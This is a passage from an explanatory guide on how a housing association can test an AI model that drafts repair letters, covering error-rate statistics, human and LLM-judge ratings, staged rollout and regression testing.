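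Staff may catch far fewer than four in five, especially once they trust the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions far more often than the repairs team would, but rare errors may be even easier to miss.

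The association can measure how often staff catch faulty drafts by planting some and having the software stop any that staff try to send. If staff catch 24 of 30, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 92%.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that their company, T-Tech, built to answer customers' questions about a referral programme without a person reading each answer. The company's limit was that fewer than 5% of the conversations reviewed by experts could contain critical errors. In a sample of 722, the experts found them in 0.7%. A 5% limit would be too high for a housing association, since a wrong answer about gas does more harm than a wrong answer about a referral bonus.

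### Building the test

The held-out test set should resemble the work the model will do next. The association can take a random sample of messages that arrived after the last training letter, remove repeats, and have each version draft replies with the same instructions and documents it would have in use. Staff should add extra cases of rare repair problems, such as broken lifts, and report the results for those cases separately.

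Raters then mark the serious and minor errors in each draft, with the policy and repairs record in front of them. If they miss a fifth of the serious errors, the true rate is a quarter higher than the rate they report. Two people should therefore read each test draft separately.

The people who wrote the training letters shouldn't be the only judges. The tuned model has learned their phrasing and their oversights, so they will tend to find its drafts natural and miss the same problems again. The association could add someone from the complaints team, who will notice wording that hints at compensation, and a few tenants, who can say whether they understood the letter.

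To compare an old and a new version, software shows a rater both drafts for the same message in random order, without showing which version wrote which. The rater picks the better one or calls it a tie. This prevents staff from favouring the new version because they worked on it.

A version can win side-by-side comparisons and still be worse in use. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent to follow the company's answer templates. An AI judge, which they had checked against human ratings, rated it above the final version in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. In a live trial, however, the template version closed fewer conversations without a human operator than the final version (78.6% against 84.4%), and experts found critical errors in more of its conversations (2.8% against 0.9%).

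### What a clean test proves

Suppose raters find no serious errors in 300 drafts. The true rate could still be above zero, because a model with a low error rate will sometimes get through 300 drafts by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the association can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

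upper limit ≈ 3 / number of drafts, when there are no errors

To show that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1%, the association needs about 3,000 drafts with no serious errors. With the 200 test replies in its 14-week calendar, it could show only that the rate is below 1.5%, even if none had a serious error.

A test that allows no errors will also fail many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 300 drafts without an error. The association can allow a few errors if it reads more drafts.

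| Serious errors found | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1% | Drafts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

The association has to choose a row before it starts, because adding drafts until the numbers look acceptable gives a bad model several chances to pass.

Showing that outputs are fit for use can therefore take more ratings than the tuning did. The association trained on 500 letters and rated 1,600 drafts during the project, but showing a rate below 0.1% would take at least 3,000 more ratings. It could use last year's messages instead of waiting for new ones, but reading each draft once, at three minutes per draft, would still take 150 hours, compared with 165 to 275 hours for the whole 14-week project.

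When a test does find errors, the organisation needs a range for the true error rate as well as the observed rate. If 5 of 200 drafts contain serious errors, the observed rate is 2.5% and the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 5.7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Because this interval includes 1%, the test can't show whether the model meets a 1% limit.

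The usual textbook formula gives 0.3% to 4.7% for the same data, which makes the worst case look better than it is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested that formula on simulated results. With 100 test questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When every answer is right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even if only 20 drafts were checked. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports using Wilson intervals, which contained the true value close to 95% of the time in its tests, even with 15 cases.

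### Do 60 wins in 100 separate two versions?

Suppose raters compare the old and new versions on 100 messages, not counting ties, and prefer the new one 60 times. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, though 61 wins would have met it. The exact 95% interval for the new version's win rate is 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes 50%.

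The new version is still probably better, and the association might reasonably adopt it if it costs nothing extra and makes serious errors no more often. With 120 wins in 200, the chance that equal versions would produce a split at least that uneven falls to about 0.6%. An organisation that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% win rate needs about 200 comparisons.

Differences in rare errors are much harder to detect. If the association tested the two versions on separate messages, it would need about 2,300 drafts from each to have the same chance of showing that the new version had halved serious errors from 2% to 1%.

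### Related cases and worn-out tests

These calculations assume that each draft is a separate piece of evidence. If five tenants in one block report the same broken boiler, the model will probably get all five replies right or all five wrong. A common approximation gives the number of independent cases:

effective number = drafts / [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation]

With 300 drafts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the drafts are equivalent to 300 / 3 = 100 independent ones. If none had a serious error, the association could then conclude only that the error rate is below 3%, rather than below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for related questions also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The association can avoid most of the problem by using one message per incident.

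Reusing a test also makes it less reliable. Suppose the association tries ten versions on the same 300 messages, and each has a true serious-error rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no serious errors. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten would show none would be about 40%. Results on the same messages will be related, so the real chance is probably lower, but the best score will still be partly due to luck.

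Staff can also make a test less reliable by reading the failures and adjusting the instructions until the model responds well to those particular messages. The association should use one set of messages for development and keep another for the final decision. Once staff have made a change based on the final set, they can move it to the development set and sample new messages to replace it.

### Can an AI judge do the testing?

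An LLM judge could read 3,000 drafts in an afternoon, but its agreement with experts varies by subject and by the kind of fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, the median was 83% and the range was 66% to 96%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

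A judge's high agreement with staff can mean very little when most outputs are good. If 99% of drafts have no serious error, a judge that passes every draft agrees with staff on 99% of them but catches none of the serious errors. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a similar result. Experts approved nearly all of 37 legal requirements that a system had written, and the judge matched the experts' verdicts no better than a constant "yes" would have.

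As with human raters, agreement falls when an answer has to meet every criterion. In *VADE* (2026), two reviewers graded 60 answers on finance and law that a judge had also graded. They agreed with the judge on 96.7% of individual criteria but on only 81.7% of whole answers. The reviewers rejected six of the 30 answers the judge had passed. The judge had failed half of the sample, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use.

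LLM judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate clinical notes and either added or altered content or removed a fact. Eight kinds of judge scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness with replies to patients. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies with their judges, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies.

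An omission leaves no wrong words to find, so a judge might pass a friendly letter about a smell of gas that never tells the tenant to leave the building. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts a note should contain, then check the note for each one, but their two versions of this method flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. The association's staff should write the list of required facts for each kind of repair.

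Judges may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient on 50 answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and combining the judges didn't help. Li and colleagues report high agreement for some groups of judges, so combining them may remove individual faults but not shared ones. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), agreement was around 60% for qualities of tone such as empathy, compared with 76% to 92% for objective criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against experts separately for each criterion.

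The T-Tech judge was useful for choosing between versions. In offline tests, it flagged unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 8.6% of the final version's answers, 13.6% of those from a version trained by SFT, and 23.5% of the template version's. Experts later found critical errors in 0.9%, 3.1% and 2.8% of live conversations, respectively. The judge and the experts both found the fewest problems in the final version, but the judge rated the template version much worse than the SFT version, while the experts found little difference between them. T-Tech relied on the experts for its acceptance limit.

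### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If staff rate a small sample that the judge has also rated, the organisation can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust its pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good drafts that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of bad drafts that it fails. Suppose the judge passes 94% of 2,000 drafts. On a human-rated sample, it passes 99 of 100 good drafts but fails only 50 of 100 bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.94 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.49, or about 90%. So about 10% of the drafts are bad, although the judge failed only 6%.

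The uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for the share of bad drafts in this example. If staff had instead rated 200 random drafts without the judge and found 20 bad ones, the interval would have been narrower, at 6% to 15%. Adding the judge's 2,000 ratings made the estimate less precise because the judge misses half of the bad drafts.

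Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On a public set of comparisons between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than using the same human ratings directly. On an easier set, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. An organisation should therefore measure its judge's accuracy before assuming it will save work.

Measuring a judge once and reusing the figures for every new version is risky, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The value q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the same judge and the same biology questions, it was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Reusing one model's figures for the other could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Old thumbs-down drafts are a convenient source of bad examples,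 but they come from an older version, so the association also needs bad examples from the new version.

For the association, a judge is most useful for finding suspect drafts. Staff can read everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it passed. The flagged drafts show what to fix, and the sample estimates the error rate among the drafts that passed.

### Releasing in stages

Good results on old messages don't guarantee that staff will use the drafts. A review of secure messaging through patient portals covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often found the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, but in live pilots few clinicians used them, and nearly all of those who did edited them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week pilot in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58% of cases but kept more than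 a tenth of its text in only 25%.

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the test missed. T-Tech tested its versions on 500 old conversations, then ran a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers divided at random between the existing bot and four AI agents. The best in-house version went into an eight-day trial against the existing bot, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. It closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the existing bot.

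A closed conversation may mean that the customer gave up, so Stoianov and colleagues also measured the share of people who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, shows why a second measure matters. AI agents shortened chats, but customers' ratings fell substantially for the chats the AI was allowed to handle.

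The association could use these stages:

| Stage | Who uses the new version | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Nobody | No serious errors in 300 drafts; all safety checks passed |
| Small trial | Two of the six staff, for two weeks | Fewer than four serious errors in about 133 drafts, and none that endangers anyone |
| Wider use | All six staff, who still read every draft | 20 random drafts a week checked by a second person |
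| Sending unread | One simple kind of letter | A separate test against a limit of 0.1% |

The small trial is meant to reveal surprises, such as a missing document or a letter that staff can't edit. It can't prove a 1% rate, since even 133 clean drafts would show only that the rate is below 2.2%. With the threshold of four, a model with a true rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of failing by bad luck.

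Before each stage, the association should decide who can switch back to the old version and under what conditions. Switching back is quick if the technician has kept the old LoRA add-on, instructions and search settings together. They should be restored together because the old add-on may work badly with new instructions. Someone should practise the switch before the trial. After switching back, staff need to check the letters the faulty version produced, since the switch doesn't correct a promise a tenant has already received.

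### Regression tests and retesting

A regression test checks that a new version can still do what the old one did. The association's test set would include every message that once caused a serious error, and the kinds of message that the model may handle worse after tuning, such as rent enquiries, messages in Polish and requests it should refuse. Staff write down what an acceptable reply must and must not contain.

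A model may reply differently to the same message each time, so one good reply is weak evidence that its outputs are fit for use. If the model wrongly offers money in 10% of its replies to a particular message, one try has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and 20 tries have an 88% chance. A simple program can search the replies for sums of money, so the extra tries take staff almost no time.

The association should repeat the regression tests after any change to the instructions, search, training data or model. Staff must also update the test when a policy changes. If the hot-water deadline moves from three days to two, a correct new letter would fail against the old answer key. When a supplier retires the base model, the replacement needs the full acceptance test and a new small trial, even if it scores better on public benchmarks.

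Retesting can take more time than sending letters unread saves. At two minutes per draft, staff spend about 350 hours a year reading all 10,400. Testing 3,000 drafts takes at least 150 hours, so even if the association could send every kind of letter unread, it would save time only if the version stayed in use for more than five months. If the test finds one serious error, the association needs to test 4,700 drafts in total, which takes about 235 hours. With 200 messages a week, it will usually do better to keep reading the drafts.
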